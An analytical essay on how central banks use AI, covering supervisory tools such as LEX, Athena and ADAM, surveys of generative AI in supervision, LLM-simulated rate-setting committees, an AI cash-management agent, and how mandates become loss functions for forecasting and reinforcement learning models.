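The Federal Reserve System's Language Extraction tool, LEX, pulls out passages on topics such as cyber risk or a bank's move to cloud computing. It starts from a list of words and clauses that experts have linked to particular risks, and is also trained on a large body of text. Examiners see the passages as text or in charts. Araujo, Doerr and colleagues report that LEX halves the time examiners spend reviewing submissions and has been good at finding sentences they had missed.

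Athena does similar work at the ECB and also answers inspectors' questions. During an inspection, a bank often sends documents in its national language, and Athena translates them into English. The inspector selects some of them and asks a list of questions. A language model answers from those documents and cites the exact source of each piece of information so that the inspector can check it. Older parts of Athena sort documents by topic, score their tone and find mentions of particular banks among millions of files.

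The Fed's search engine for examiners does less than Athena. It returns documents "in original unaltered form", so it cannot misquote them, though it can retrieve the wrong ones, and examiners still have to read them. Athena saves more time but can make more kinds of mistakes. Its source references help inspectors catch false statements, but don't help them notice relevant passages that the answer left out.

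The ECB's NAVI draws diagrams of connections, such as who owns a bank and through which companies. A supervisor assessing a merger can hide owners with stakes below a chosen percentage and follow the remaining links to look for conflicts of interest. If an investment fund gets into trouble, the same kind of diagram shows which banks have lent to it or have other links to it.

Two more Innovation Hub projects are about document review. Raven is meant to answer questions about banks' cyber security documents, such as whether a bank has a policy on notifying people of a data breach. AISE is a set of tools for on-site supervision that would extract data, look for patterns and help generate reports. Both were still under way in October 2025, and the BIS gave no results for either.

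A few projects go well beyond search. One authority is developing a language model application to assess the minutes of board meetings (Prenio 2025, *Starting with the basics*). It would report how far each director dominated the discussion, how much opinions differed, and how much reputational risk the bank faces. Minutes are a poor record of power, though, because a director who barely speaks may have settled the matter before the meeting.

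### Inspecting the loans

Inspectors next check whether the bank's loans are worth what it claims. A large mortgage lender may have millions of borrowers, so inspectors can look at only a sample of the files. The ECB's OSICredit takes in detailed data on each loan, checks the quality of the data and lets the inspector divide the portfolio into groups. Machine learning can then suggest files of particular interest. Inspectors review each chosen file themselves and record the results in the same program.

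Supervisors in Brazil use a tool called ADAM to estimate which borrowers are riskier than a bank has judged. A bank sets aside money, called a provision, for the losses it expects on a loan. Provisions reduce profit and capital, so a bank under pressure has a reason to keep them low. ADAM uses about 300 pieces of data on each borrower and sorts them with three models, which its developers trained on almost 11,000 analyses by supervisors.

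One model identifies borrowers likely to cause a total loss. It uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each designed to reduce the errors of the earlier trees. The other models identify expected losses of 70% and 50%, for which there were fewer training examples. They are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations whose settings the program adjusts during training. The developers first trained a network on the total losses and reused its early layers, so that the new models had less to learn from the smaller sample.

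Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a builder and set aside $500,000 against losses. If ADAM puts the builder in the 70% group, the expected loss is $7 million and the provision is $6.5 million short. If the bank has $100 million of capital and $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, covering the shortfall would reduce its capital ratio from 10% to about 9.4%, before tax effects.

ADAM can analyse three million borrowers in a day. Supervisors get a list of borrowers for whom the bank's provisions look too low, with an explanation of each prediction and an estimate of how correcting the provision would affect the bank's capital. This is much more useful than a score alone, because supervisors can ask the bank about specific borrowers. But Araujo, Doerr and colleagues give no error rate, and because the models were trained on supervisors' analyses, they may repeat supervisors' mistakes.

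### Agreeing on a rating and writing the letter

US examiners rate a bank from 1, the best, to 5, based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market movements. No tool in the Fed's inventory assigns that rating, but two planned quality control models would help check examiners' work. One models banks' performance and the other their ratings, both partly from news articles. Presumably a large gap between a model's result and the examiners' rating would prompt a second look. That could catch careless ratings, but it could also teach examiners that the easiest rating to defend is the one that fits the model's result. This would be a problem if they had seen something at the bank that was never in the news.

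Supervisors then write to the bank about what it has to fix, and the bank may do little if the letter is vague. Experts at the Central Bank of Malaysia labelled sentences from old letters by tone, such as "forceful" or "neutral". Supervisors now use a language model trained on those labels to check whether a draft has the tone they intended. A related tool finds similar sentences in past letters for them to adapt. The Fed's tools for letters do even less of the writing. They only count terms, though a planned one would score how consistent the style is.

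None of the 21 tools from the Fed's supervision division is listed as generative AI in the inventory. The Board also has general chatbots for first drafts and summaries, with between 1,001 and 5,000 users. Some supervisors may well be drafting with them, but the inventory does not break down users by division.

### Generative AI in supervision

Prenio surveyed 42 financial authorities between January and March 2025 for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute. Twelve (29%) were using generative AI in supervision, another 20 (48%) were developing or experimenting with it, and the other ten (24%) reported none of these. The respondents belonged to a network for sharing experience of supervisory technology, so they were probably keener on it than the average authority. Even so, 29% is far below the 88% in the Irving Fisher Committee's survey, which asked about use anywhere in the institution.

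Most of the applications in use did what Prenio calls basic document processing, often with public tools such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek. "Basic" is slightly misleading because, besides summaries and translations, the category includes drafting inspection reports, supervisory decisions and messages to banks, where an uncorrected error has the most direct consequences.

Most tools for looking up regulations were still experimental or in development. They typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the authority's own documents for passages related to a question, then instructs a language model to answer from them. If the answer includes citations, a supervisor can check it against the rule itself. The search can still miss an important exception, and one authority was adding ranking methods and a dictionary of acronyms to find better passages.

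Experiments concentrated on these look-up tools and on document review, where the model also does part of the assessment. One authority is building a tool for recovery plans, which set out how a large bank would restore its finances in a crisis. The tool checks whether a plan contains the required elements, classifies them, gives reasons and marks points for a supervisor to examine. Another authority's tool summarises auditors' reports on payment companies and sorts the companies by how well they comply. Supervisors use the results to choose which companies to examine next and which might face enforcement, so misreading a report can cause the tool to rank a company wrongly.

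Some respondents expected generative AI to give them more accurate information. But the challenges respondents cited most often when trying to make it part of their work were inaccurate information and getting supervisors to accept it. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about errors while a tool is only an optional reference.

### What the published evidence measures

Brazil provides the best evidence that suptech changes what banks do. *Technological innovation in bank supervision*, a summary of a study by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, calls the effect of suptech on risky banks "largely unexamined" and describes the study as the first empirical analysis. The study covers 1,285 institutions that lend to companies. Supervisors acted on alerts from an early-warning system at 204 of them between 2010 and 2022.

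The researchers compared the change at these banks in the two years after supervisors acted with the change at other banks over the same period. For example, if bad loans rose from 5% to 6.5% of assets at the affected banks and from 5% to 5.5% at the others, the estimated effect would be one percentage point, or a fifth of the original level. The actual estimated effect was an increase of roughly 20% in both reported bad loans and provisions.

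The additional bad loans had probably been bad before supervisors acted. Afterward, the banks lowered their ratings of their riskiest borrowers, bringing them closer to other banks' ratings of the same borrowers. The banks also cut credit by 5% to borrowers who were behind on their payments, relative to sounder ones. Those weaker firms then lost about 1% of their employees and revenue. Degryse and colleagues found no significant effect on the banks' capital ratios.

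The paper attributes the result mainly to banks learning what supervisors care about and can find out. Few of the alerts concerned loans, yet banks changed how they made and reported loans. The effect was larger when experienced supervisors handled the case, and it spread to other banks headquartered in the same municipality.

This is good evidence that acting on alerts works, but weaker evidence for AI. Every case in the study includes both an alert and a supervisor who acted on it, and an equally well-targeted email might have had the same effect without the software. Supervisors also did not choose the banks at random, although the main result held when the researchers compared affected banks with similar unaffected ones. The system's exact workings are confidential, but some of the hypothetical triggers that Degryse and colleagues describe, such as branch deposits that do not add up,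 need only arithmetic to detect. The study covers only alerts that led to action, so it cannot show how many alerts were a waste of time or how many weak banks the system missed.

The ECB's evidence is about speed. Its Heimdall tool translates questionnaires about people whom banks want to appoint to their boards and flags possible problems. Hoppe credits it with helping to cut the average assessment from 109 days in 2023 to 97 in 2024. Banks care about how long assessments take, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate Heimdall's effect from the effects of changes in staffing or in the number of difficult cases. Hoppe also reports that software robots complete tasks up to 15 times faster than people do, but these robots automate routine steps, which need not involve AI.

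The claim that LEX halves review time is more impressive, but Araujo, Doerr and colleagues give no sample size or description of a test. It would be useful to know how many important passages examiners found with and without LEX, since halving the time is no gain if they miss more. McCaul's figures of 14 applications and more than 3,500 users in three years are evidence that the ECB and national supervisors have invested in suptech, but they don't measure whether banks are any safer. Most of the other tools don't even have a measured time saving.

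### Tools that never become part of the work

A tool can also be accurate but make no difference because supervisors ignore it. In Prenio's 2025 survey, only one authority had a generative AI application that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. Most of the others with applications in use let supervisors decide whether to use them.

Older suptech had a similar problem. *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024) found it unclear whether the tools that authorities had deployed had become part of supervision. Tools for assessing financial risk seem to have done comparatively well. Fewer than half of the authorities with deployed tools had one, but almost two thirds of those with a tool critical to their work did. This may be because supervisors have to produce risk assessments anyway.

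A permanent team seems to help authorities get tools past the experimental stage. In research for the BIS, Gambacorta, Prenio and Lauridsen found that a dedicated suptech unit was the most important factor in increasing the number of tools an authority deployed. But a deployed tool may still have few users, and an authority that is already serious about suptech is more likely to set up a unit. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* concluded in 2026 that supervisors were still at an early stage overall, held back by a lack of skills, old computer systems and rules on where data may be kept.

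Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) reports that supervisors complained in November 2026 about AI "toys" that nobody had properly embedded in the work. According to the same report, the difficulty is staying agile while building strong data and governance structures. A small team can quickly build a chatbot if colleagues are free to ignore its answers. Once an examination depends on the tool, someone has to keep its data current, test each new version and plan for outages.

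## What can AI contribute to monetary policy analysis?

Setting interest rates takes more than a forecast. Staff also have to work out why inflation is where it is, how the public will interpret the committee's next statement and what a different decision might lead to. AI can help with some of this. The evidence is strongest for sorting text, because researchers can compare a model's labels with those of human experts. The evidence for simulated rate-setting committees is weaker, because matching past decisions is a poor test of them.

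### Labelling a sentence as hawkish or dovish

Economists call a statement hawkish if it favours higher interest rates and dovish if it favours lower ones. Markets react to this tone, so a statement that sounds more hawkish than the committee intended can push up borrowing costs without any change in the official rate.

In *CB-LMs*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) built language models at the BIS for central bank text. They started from two small general models, Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa, and trained them in two stages. First they hid words in 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches and had the models guess each hidden word from the words on either side, which requires no labelling. Then they trained the models to reproduce the labels that experts had given to sentences: hawkish, dovish or neutral.

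The best-known result concerns the first stage. The BIS told G20 finance ministers that this retraining raises accuracy in parsing monetary terminology from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. The test used 100 stock phrases, each with a word missing from the middle, such as "Bretton … system" or "Capital … ratio". BERT filled in 53 correctly, RoBERTa 60 and the retrained models about 90. This indicates that training on thousands of central bank papers helps a model complete central bankers' set phrases, but it is weak evidence that the model can identify what a sentence implies for interest rates.

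The retraining helped much less on that harder task. The researchers trained the models on 80% of 1,243 sentences from Fed statements issued between 1997 and 2010, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 different splits. RoBERTa labelled 81% correctly without retraining on central bank texts and about 84% with it, a difference of seven or eight sentences in a test set of roughly 250. BERT did not clearly improve. A label counted as correct if it matched the experts' label. Some sentences are hard even for experts, such as "the policy path remains data-dependent", an example Gambacorta and colleagues give.

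They also tried general-purpose models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% on the Fed sentences, and 81% when the prompt included similar sentences with their labels. GPT-3.5 rose from 56% to 88% after training on the labelled sentences, though this was tested on only one split of the data. The large models did better than the retrained ones on longer texts. On 237 short news items, mostly about speeches by Fed governors, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 scored 80% and 81% with no special training, while the best retrained model scored 65%.

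These models are now more than two years old, and the gap on long texts has probably widened since. A small model still has practical advantages. A central bank can run it on its own computers, so draft statements stay inside the bank. It can also keep the same version for years to reproduce old results.

### Three ways to score the same report

*From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) examines how much newer text-analysis tools add by comparing three generations of them on all 43 issues of the ECB's Financial Stability Review from 2004 to 2025. The Review is about weaknesses in the financial system, but the same methods work on statements about interest rates.

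The oldest tool is a list of 96 positive and 295 negative words. It is free and gives the same answer every time, but it scores "the contraction is deepening" and "the contraction is easing" identically. The second, FinBERT, is a version of BERT trained on financial news. It labels whole sentences, so it can handle negation. The third is a three-step prompt for a GPT model. The model first selects sentences that contain a judgement about financial stability risk, then classifies each as backward-looking or forward-looking, and finally labels the risk as rising, falling or neither. About half of the sentences passed the first step.

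For each issue, the net score is the share of negative sentences minus the share of positive ones. If 45% of sentences are negative and 20% are positive, the score is 0.25. The three series moved closely together over the two decades, with correlations of 0.84 between the word list and FinBERT, 0.82 between the word list and GPT, and 0.73 between FinBERT and GPT. A correlation of 1 would mean that two series moved in perfect proportion. A word list is therefore mostly adequate for tracking broad swings in tone.

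The GPT series showed more risk than the others before the 2008 financial crisis. This may be because the first step removes descriptive sentences that dilute the signal, or because of look-ahead leakage. Fell and colleagues recommend the GPT series as a cross-check and do not treat it as the most accurate.

ECB staff have also used a GPT model to look for events that might set off a crisis in Financial Times articles, drawn from a collection of about 1.1 million. For each article that warns of such an event, the model scores the event's probability and severity, each from 0 to 3. The indicator is the average of probability times severity over all relevant articles, counting those without a warning as zero. If 10 out of 100 relevant articles score 2 for probability and 3 for severity, and the rest contain no warning, the indicator is 0.6.

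The measure peaked around the crises of 2008 and 2011, the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. It also improved estimates of how bad growth could get a year ahead more than established risk indices did. Hindsight is a problem here too, and the researchers say the prompts they wrote to limit it are only a partial remedy.

### A neural network with separate parts

Rate-setters want to know what is causing inflation because the right response depends on the cause. Inflation caused by a jump in import prices may fade without a rate rise. Waiting to raise rates is riskier if firms and households have started to expect high inflation.

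The BIS describes a neural network by Buckmann and colleagues that splits services inflation into the parts due to inertia (past inflation carrying on), expectations, the output gap (how far output is above or below the economy's normal capacity) and price pressure from abroad.

An ordinary neural network mixes all its inputs from the first layer onward, so no part of it corresponds to "expectations". To get separate contributions, an economist can sort the inputs into groups beforehand, give each group its own small network, and add up the results only at the end:

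*services inflation = inertia part + expectations part + output-gap part + external part*

Suppose the four parts come to 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points. The model adds them to estimate services inflation at 5%, so staff can see directly that expectations account for 1.5 points. In the Czech inflation forest, researchers had to calculate Shapley values afterwards to get a similar breakdown. Each part can still be nonlinear. For example, the output-gap part might hardly change while the economy has spare capacity and then rise steeply once it overheats, which a linear model would miss.

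The results depend heavily on how the economist sorts the inputs, though. Wage growth could go under inertia or expectations, and that choice changes the share of inflation attributed to expectations. If two groups of inputs move together, as energy prices and expectations seem to have done in the Czech data, many splits between them fit the past about equally well. The parts are easy to read, but they do not prove what caused the inflation.

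### Simulated rate-setting committees

Several research teams have had language models play the members of the Federal Open Market Committee. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulates a meeting in five stages. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), agents see one another's rate decisions and revise their own over several rounds. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy on the Fed's 2023 and 2024 meetings, which equals 15 out of 16 regular meetings. Always predicting "no change" would have been right at nine of them.

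*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) reports a much longer test, covering 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Twelve agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each play a real voter. The first prompt opens with "You are {name}, a Federal Reserve official with the following characteristics", then lists the member's philosophy, concerns and district, followed by the economic data available at the time. Each agent must return a recommended rate, at least 200 words of reasoning, a confidence score and the three factors that mattered most.

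In the meeting that follows, the chair names the main dilemma and the members discuss the economy. They state their preferred rates only in a second round. After each argument, a listener's new view is a weighted average of its old view and the speaker's, with confident members putting more weight on their own. For example, a member at 3.5% who gives a weight of 0.2 to an argument for 4% moves to 3.6%. The chair then proposes a rate and everyone votes. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

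The table compares the simulation with three simpler methods. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the Fed usually changes interest rates in steps of 25 basis points.

| Method | Average error (basis points) | Within 25 basis points | Right direction, 74 meetings where the Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 94.5% | 91.9% |
| Same agents' opinions, combined by a voting formula | 7.5 | 91.7% | 90.5% |
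| No change | 12.6 | 88.1% | 0% |
| Taylor rule (a formula based on inflation and economic slack) | 39.6 | 29.4% | 66.2% |

Forecasting no change in interest rates comes within 25 basis points of the Fed's decision at 88% of meetings, so the simulation's 94.5% is less impressive than it sounds. The simulation does much better than the no-change forecast when the Fed changes rates, though it tends to underestimate large moves. In 2022 it typically raised rates by 50 basis points when the Fed raised them by 75.

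The researchers also gave it a lot of help. Before each meeting, they reset it to the true current rate and gave the agents the Fed's previous statement, which often contains hints about the next decision. The backtest does not include a comparison with interest-rate futures, which traders use to bet on that decision and which would be a tougher benchmark.

The debate did not make the forecasts better. The voting formula, which uses the same opinions without discussion, had a slightly smaller average error. Discussion mainly produced agreement, as removing the economic round or the chair's opening raised dissent by roughly 40%. So the match with past decisions mostly shows that a language model can predict the next rate from good data and the last rate. It does not show that the agents persuade one another as real members do. A realistic number of dissents does not show this either, because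 the researchers calibrated the dissent threshold to the historical rate of dissent.

GPT-4o can recall 97% of the past decisions when asked directly, which makes any backtest suspect. However, the simulation's average error was similar for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended. Forecasts made in advance avoid the problem. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a cut at the April meeting and a rise in June, but the Fed held its rate at both. A corrected version of the program gets both right, but only in hindsight. The April forecast for October was 3.75%. Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, reports that the Fed kept its range at 3.75% to 4% that month, so the forecast missed the midpoint by 0.125 percentage points, half the usual step. The researchers have promised to record forecasts in the week before each meeting from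 July 2026, which will provide more useful tests.

The simulation is mainly used to run experiments that cannot be found in the historical record. In one, a president demands a rate cut of a full percentage point. If only the chair gives in, the other members vote the proposal down and the rate hardly changes. If the president campaigns in public, the committee's rate falls by about 10 basis points.

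In another experiment, the researchers simulated a period in which unemployment rose while inflation stayed high, and replaced four of the twelve committee members with either past hawks or past doves. By December, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. By comparison, giving the Fed a mandate for inflation alone raised the simulated rate in 2021 and 2022 by about 6 basis points per meeting.

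I would not read these numbers as estimates for the real Fed.

The chair is weak partly because the researchers wrote a rule that replaces a defeated proposal with the median. The 168-point gap builds up over four consecutive meetings, while the backtest checked one meeting at a time.

Holm-Hadulla (2026), an ECB monetary policy economist, notes in a critique, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, that an earlier version was much less accurate in an "unconditional" test, presumably one without the reset before each meeting. Holm-Hadulla adds that real committees decide on their wording and on bond purchases as well as the rate, and that their members read different sources, while the agents all get the same information. A simulated committee may still be useful for rehearsing objections to a proposal, since weak objections are easy to discard.

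### An AI agent as a bank's cash manager

Language models can also stand in for commercial banks. Banks settle large payments through systems such as the Fed's Fedwire, partly with money borrowed from the central bank against collateral. A cash manager who holds too little money has to delay payments, while holding too much ties up collateral unnecessarily. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave this job to OpenAI's o3 model. Each prompt began by asking the model to pretend to be a cash manager at a bank, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times.

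| Situation in the prompt | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next period | Delay both payments | 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 |
| Choose how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, with $5 to pay now, a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period, and a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period | Set aside $5 | 8 |

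Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model closely replicates prudent cash management. But they did not ask real cash managers the same questions, and the first two prompts give no costs, so those problems have no clear right answer. They call the model's second answer not fully optimal, because it neither keeps all the money nor makes full use of the expected $2. The model also looks too cautious. When they cut the chance of the urgent payment in the first problem to 0.1%, it still delayed both small payments in seven of ten runs.

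In the third problem, the model's choice is sensible but its reasoning contains a mistake. Setting aside $5 costs 7.5 cents and covers everything if both incoming payments arrive. The model estimated the risk of having to borrow at 0.045%, considering only the case in which neither arrives. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short when the urgent payment comes, and the chance of that is about 1.8%, about 40 times the model's estimate. Setting aside $5 is still the cheapest choice here, but the same mistake could be expensive with other numbers.

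In another test, an agent filled in an online form of similar questions by itself. It tended to ask for human help when something looked wrong, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends $1 million to $5 million. In the paper's more modest journal version, Aldasoro and Desai ask whether such models "can assist with" the work.

Central banks could use agents like this to study how banks might respond to a change in payment rules. But if every simulated bank has the same excessive caution and holds back payments because of a one-in-a-thousand risk, the simulation will show more delays than a real payment system would have.

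### Drafting, summarising and coding

The Irving Fisher Committee's survey found that staff mostly use language models for the more ordinary work of producing text and code. Code is fairly easy to check, because an economist can run a new program on old data and compare the results with known ones. A summary that leaves out an important qualification is harder to catch without reading the original.

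*Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of work with text, much of it still experimental. Denmark's central bank uses language models to track the skills that employers ask for in job advertisements, and the Bundesbank has a tool that sorts documents into categories. When the Bank of Italy compared AI summaries with human ones, readers with more education and more familiarity with the bank's *Economic Bulletin* tended to prefer the human summaries. Rate-setters are presumably that kind of reader, so a summary that suits the general public may not suit them.

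Fell and colleagues suggest using AI to score the tone of each chapter in successive human-written drafts of the Financial Stability Review and compare it with the risk ranking staff had agreed. If a chapter became more alarming while the ranking stayed the same, an editor would review it. This seems a sensible use, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and the editor still decides on the wording. But the drafts are confidential, so a central bank would need rules on which outside models may process them and how long the supplier may keep them.

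### How much of this reaches the rate-setters?

There is little published evidence that the papers rate-setters read before a vote include AI output. The clearest cases are forecasts, such as those from the Czech forest model for inflation and the machine learning that supplements the ECB's core forecasting model. The ECB has also published its news indicator in the Financial Stability Review, an official report that does not make proposals on interest rates. Fell and colleagues write there that such tools can complement expert judgement but not replace it.

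The Bank of England has a looser link to this research. Kazinnik and Sinclair thank participants at a meeting of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, for comments on the simulated Fed. People at that meeting evidently discussed the research, but discussing it is very different from using it to prepare a decision.

The Fed publishes staff briefing documents and members' prepared statements after about five years, so the first ones written since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should appear around the start of 2028. Even then, they may not show which charts or paragraphs a language model helped produce.

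## How is a legal mandate turned into a goal for a model?

Before anyone can train a model, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake and how bad each mistake is. Central bank laws set goals but leave such details to the institution, so several people make the decisions needed to turn the statute into a working program. The last of them is often an analyst, who may not realise that this is a policy choice.

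The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) recommends governance that keeps AI uses in line with the institution's objectives. It also adopts a definition under which an AI system may serve "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective is hard to compare with a mandate because nobody has written it down.

### From the statute to the training data

In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) trained a program to set US interest rates in a simulated economy. Their paper, which the Bundesbank published, records nearly every choice they made in turning the Fed's mandate into the program's goal.

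| Step | Question | Who decided | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Which goals count? | Congress | Employment, prices and long-term interest rates |
| Strategy document | What are stable prices? | The Federal Open Market Committee | 2% inflation over the longer run, with no fixed number for employment |
| Measurable target | Which statistics represent the goals? | The two researchers | A broad price index and the output gap |
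| Loss function | How bad is each miss? | The two researchers | Squared misses, equally weighted |
| Training data | Which past does the program learn from? | The two researchers | The United States from mid-1987 to mid-2007 |

The goal for long-term interest rates was gone by the third step. The Fed defines its 2% target with a price index for consumer spending, but the researchers used one for everything the economy produces, because it is closer to inflation in the models they planned to use for later tests. They replaced employment with the output gap for the same reason. Nobody can observe the economy's capacity directly, so that gap depends on an estimate of it by the Congressional Budget Office. They ended the data in 2007 because the Fed responded to the financial crisis partly by buying bonds, which their program could not do. The program therefore learned from two decades in which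 inflation never exceeded 4.2%.

A central bank can change its strategy document while the law stays the same. In 2020 the Fed's committee began aiming for inflation that averages 2% over time, without stating the averaging period, and in 2025 it dropped that approach. Until 2021 the ECB aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%". Under the same treaty, it now aims for 2% over the medium term and considers misses on either side equally undesirable. A loss function for the old aim would have to penalise 2.5% inflation more than 1.5%, while one for the new aim would penalise them equally.

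### The missing weight

Economists usually write a central bank's loss function like this:

*loss = (inflation − target)² + λ × (output gap)²*

Squaring makes misses of the same size equally bad in either direction, and large misses disproportionately bad. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a gap in output matters compared with a miss on inflation.

Suppose a committee with a 2% target has two options. If it leaves its rate alone, it expects 4% inflation and output at capacity, for a loss of 4. If it raises the rate, it expects 3% inflation and output 2% below capacity, for a loss of 1 + 4λ, where λ is the weight it puts on output. The losses are equal when λ is 0.75, so the committee should raise the rate if its λ is lower and leave it alone if its λ is higher.

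Neither the Fed's law nor the ECB's specifies λ, the weight on output. The Federal Reserve Act lists its goals without weights. The EU treaty puts price stability first, which suggests a small λ. But no λ above zero can reproduce a strict ranking, because a large enough output gap will outweigh a small miss on inflation. Setting λ to zero would remove output from the formula, even though the treaty gives the ECB secondary goals.

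Hinterlang and Tänzer gave inflation and the output gap equal weights, so their λ is 1. The Fed's mandate refers to employment, however, and they note in a footnote that equal weights on inflation and *unemployment* would give the output gap only a quarter of the weight it has in their formula. This follows from Okun's law, a rule of thumb that output 2% below capacity goes with unemployment about one point too high. Either version could be called equal treatment of the mandate's two halves, yet the choice can change the decision. In the example above, a λ of 1 favours leaving the rate alone (4 against 5), while a λ of 0.25 favours raising it (2 against 4). Hinterlang and Tänzer kept the larger weight because another study had found that something similar improved people's welfare in a model economy.

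For computational reasons, they also added a penalty that has no basis in the mandate. Any miss of more than two percentage points incurred an extra penalty of ten times its square. An inflation miss of 1.9 points therefore had a total penalty of 1.8, while a miss of 2.1 points had one of about 46. The extra penalty helped steer the program away from bad outcomes in training, but it also made the program treat 4.1% inflation as far worse than 3.9%.

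Central banks face the same choices without AI. The Bundesbank (2023) describes "optimal policy projections", which start from what markets expect the central bank to do and use an optimisation procedure to find a policy path that would better fulfil the mandate. *A primer on optimal policy projections* (Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate them in a textbook model. For these projections too, an economist has to choose what the procedure should optimise.

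### What forecasting models minimise

Most central bank models forecast and do not recommend a policy, so their loss functions need not include the mandate. They usually use squared error. If inflation turns out to be 5%, forecasts of 3% and 7% both have a loss of 4. For a rate-setting committee, these are very different mistakes, since the first could lead it to raise its rate too late and the second to raise it unnecessarily.

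The quantile loss penalizes forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. For the 90th percentile of inflation, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which inflation exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. Suppose the chance of inflation exceeding the current forecast is 30%. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per point in 30% of cases and increases it by 0.1 per point in the other 70%, so the average loss falls. Raising it further keeps lowering the average loss until the chance of inflation exceeding the forecast is 10%, when the expected reduction and increase are both 0.09 per point and the forecast is the 90th percentile.

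The most accurate forecasting model may not be the most useful one. Suppose inflation is 2% in 18 quarters and 5% in two. One model always forecasts 2.3%. Another forecasts 5% in both high quarters and in four of the others, and 2% in the rest. The first model's root mean squared error is 0.9 points and the second's is 1.3, so the first ranks higher in a standard comparison, even though it never warns of a surge. The second catches both surges but gives four false alarms. If missing a surge does more than twice the harm of a false alarm, the committee is better off with the second model.

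### Which banks to flag

Supervisors face this trade-off whenever a model ranks banks by risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks will fail, and supervisors can choose between two cut-offs for closer examination.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Banks flagged | 150 | 40 |
| Failing banks caught | 16 | 10 |
| Failing banks missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 134 | 30 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 334 | 530 |
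| Total cost if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 154 | 80 |

The same model with the same data works with either threshold. The two are equally good if missing a failing bank is about 17 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. Anyone who chooses B has in effect decided that the ratio is lower than 17, even if they have never thought about it.

Accuracy does not help. Threshold A classifies 86% of banks correctly and B classifies 96%, but a model that flags nobody would score 98%.

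If the model gives each bank a probability of failure, the right cut-off for flagging a bank depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is *k* times as bad and an examination always prevents the harm. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss from leaving a bank alone is then *k* times its probability of failure, and the expected loss from flagging it is its probability of survival. Flagging has the lower expected loss when the probability of failure is above 1/(*k* + 1). This cut-off is 2% if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and 17% if it is five times as bad. Classification software commonly uses a default of 50%, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is much worse, an analyst who keeps the default is setting a very lenient supervisory policy.

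The number of examiners may also determine the threshold. A supervisor with staff for 40 close examinations will choose something like threshold B, however much harm a failure would do. That may be unavoidable, but the head of supervision should know that the threshold was chosen to fit the budget.

The Federal Reserve uses a model of this kind to sort community banks into risk tiers. The Fed's AI inventory has fields for the problem a tool addresses, its expected benefits, its outputs and its data. It has no field for cut-offs or for how serious each kind of error is relative to the others, and the entry for this model gives neither. The Fed may well have weighed these errors internally, but an outsider cannot tell who did so or what they decided.

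### Teaching a program to set interest rates

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score after each one and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores. Because nobody shows it the right answers, the score is its only source of information about its goal. This makes the method a good test of what a written objective leads to.

Hinterlang and Tänzer first built a simulated economy in which to train the program. It has two equations, fitted to US data, that predict inflation and the output gap from recent values of both and of the interest rate. They made a linear version and one using small neural networks. The neural networks fitted the data 25% better.

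The program has no access to the equations. Each quarter it observes inflation and the output gap and sets an interest rate of zero or more. The equations and a random shock then determine the next quarter's values, and the loss function gives the score. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future score from choosing a given rate in a given situation. The program adjusts its rule towards rates with higher estimated scores. Each round of training covered 500 simulated histories of up to 50 quarters.

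The researchers tested the learned rules by replaying 1987 to 2007 with the same shocks but a different interest-rate rule. They compared the learned rules with simple ones such as the Taylor rule, which sets the rate at 1% plus 1.5 times inflation plus half the output gap. The balanced-approach rule responds twice as strongly to the output gap. The table gives the average loss without the extra penalty, and a lower loss is better.

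| Rule | Linear economy | Neural network economy |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual decisions | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Learned linear rule | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Learned nonlinear rule | not trained | 1.04 |

The learned rules beat the Fed's record by 6% in the linear economy and by up to 45% in the network economy. The comparison is partly unfair, because the Fed was not trying to minimise this formula and had to work with early growth estimates that statisticians later revised.

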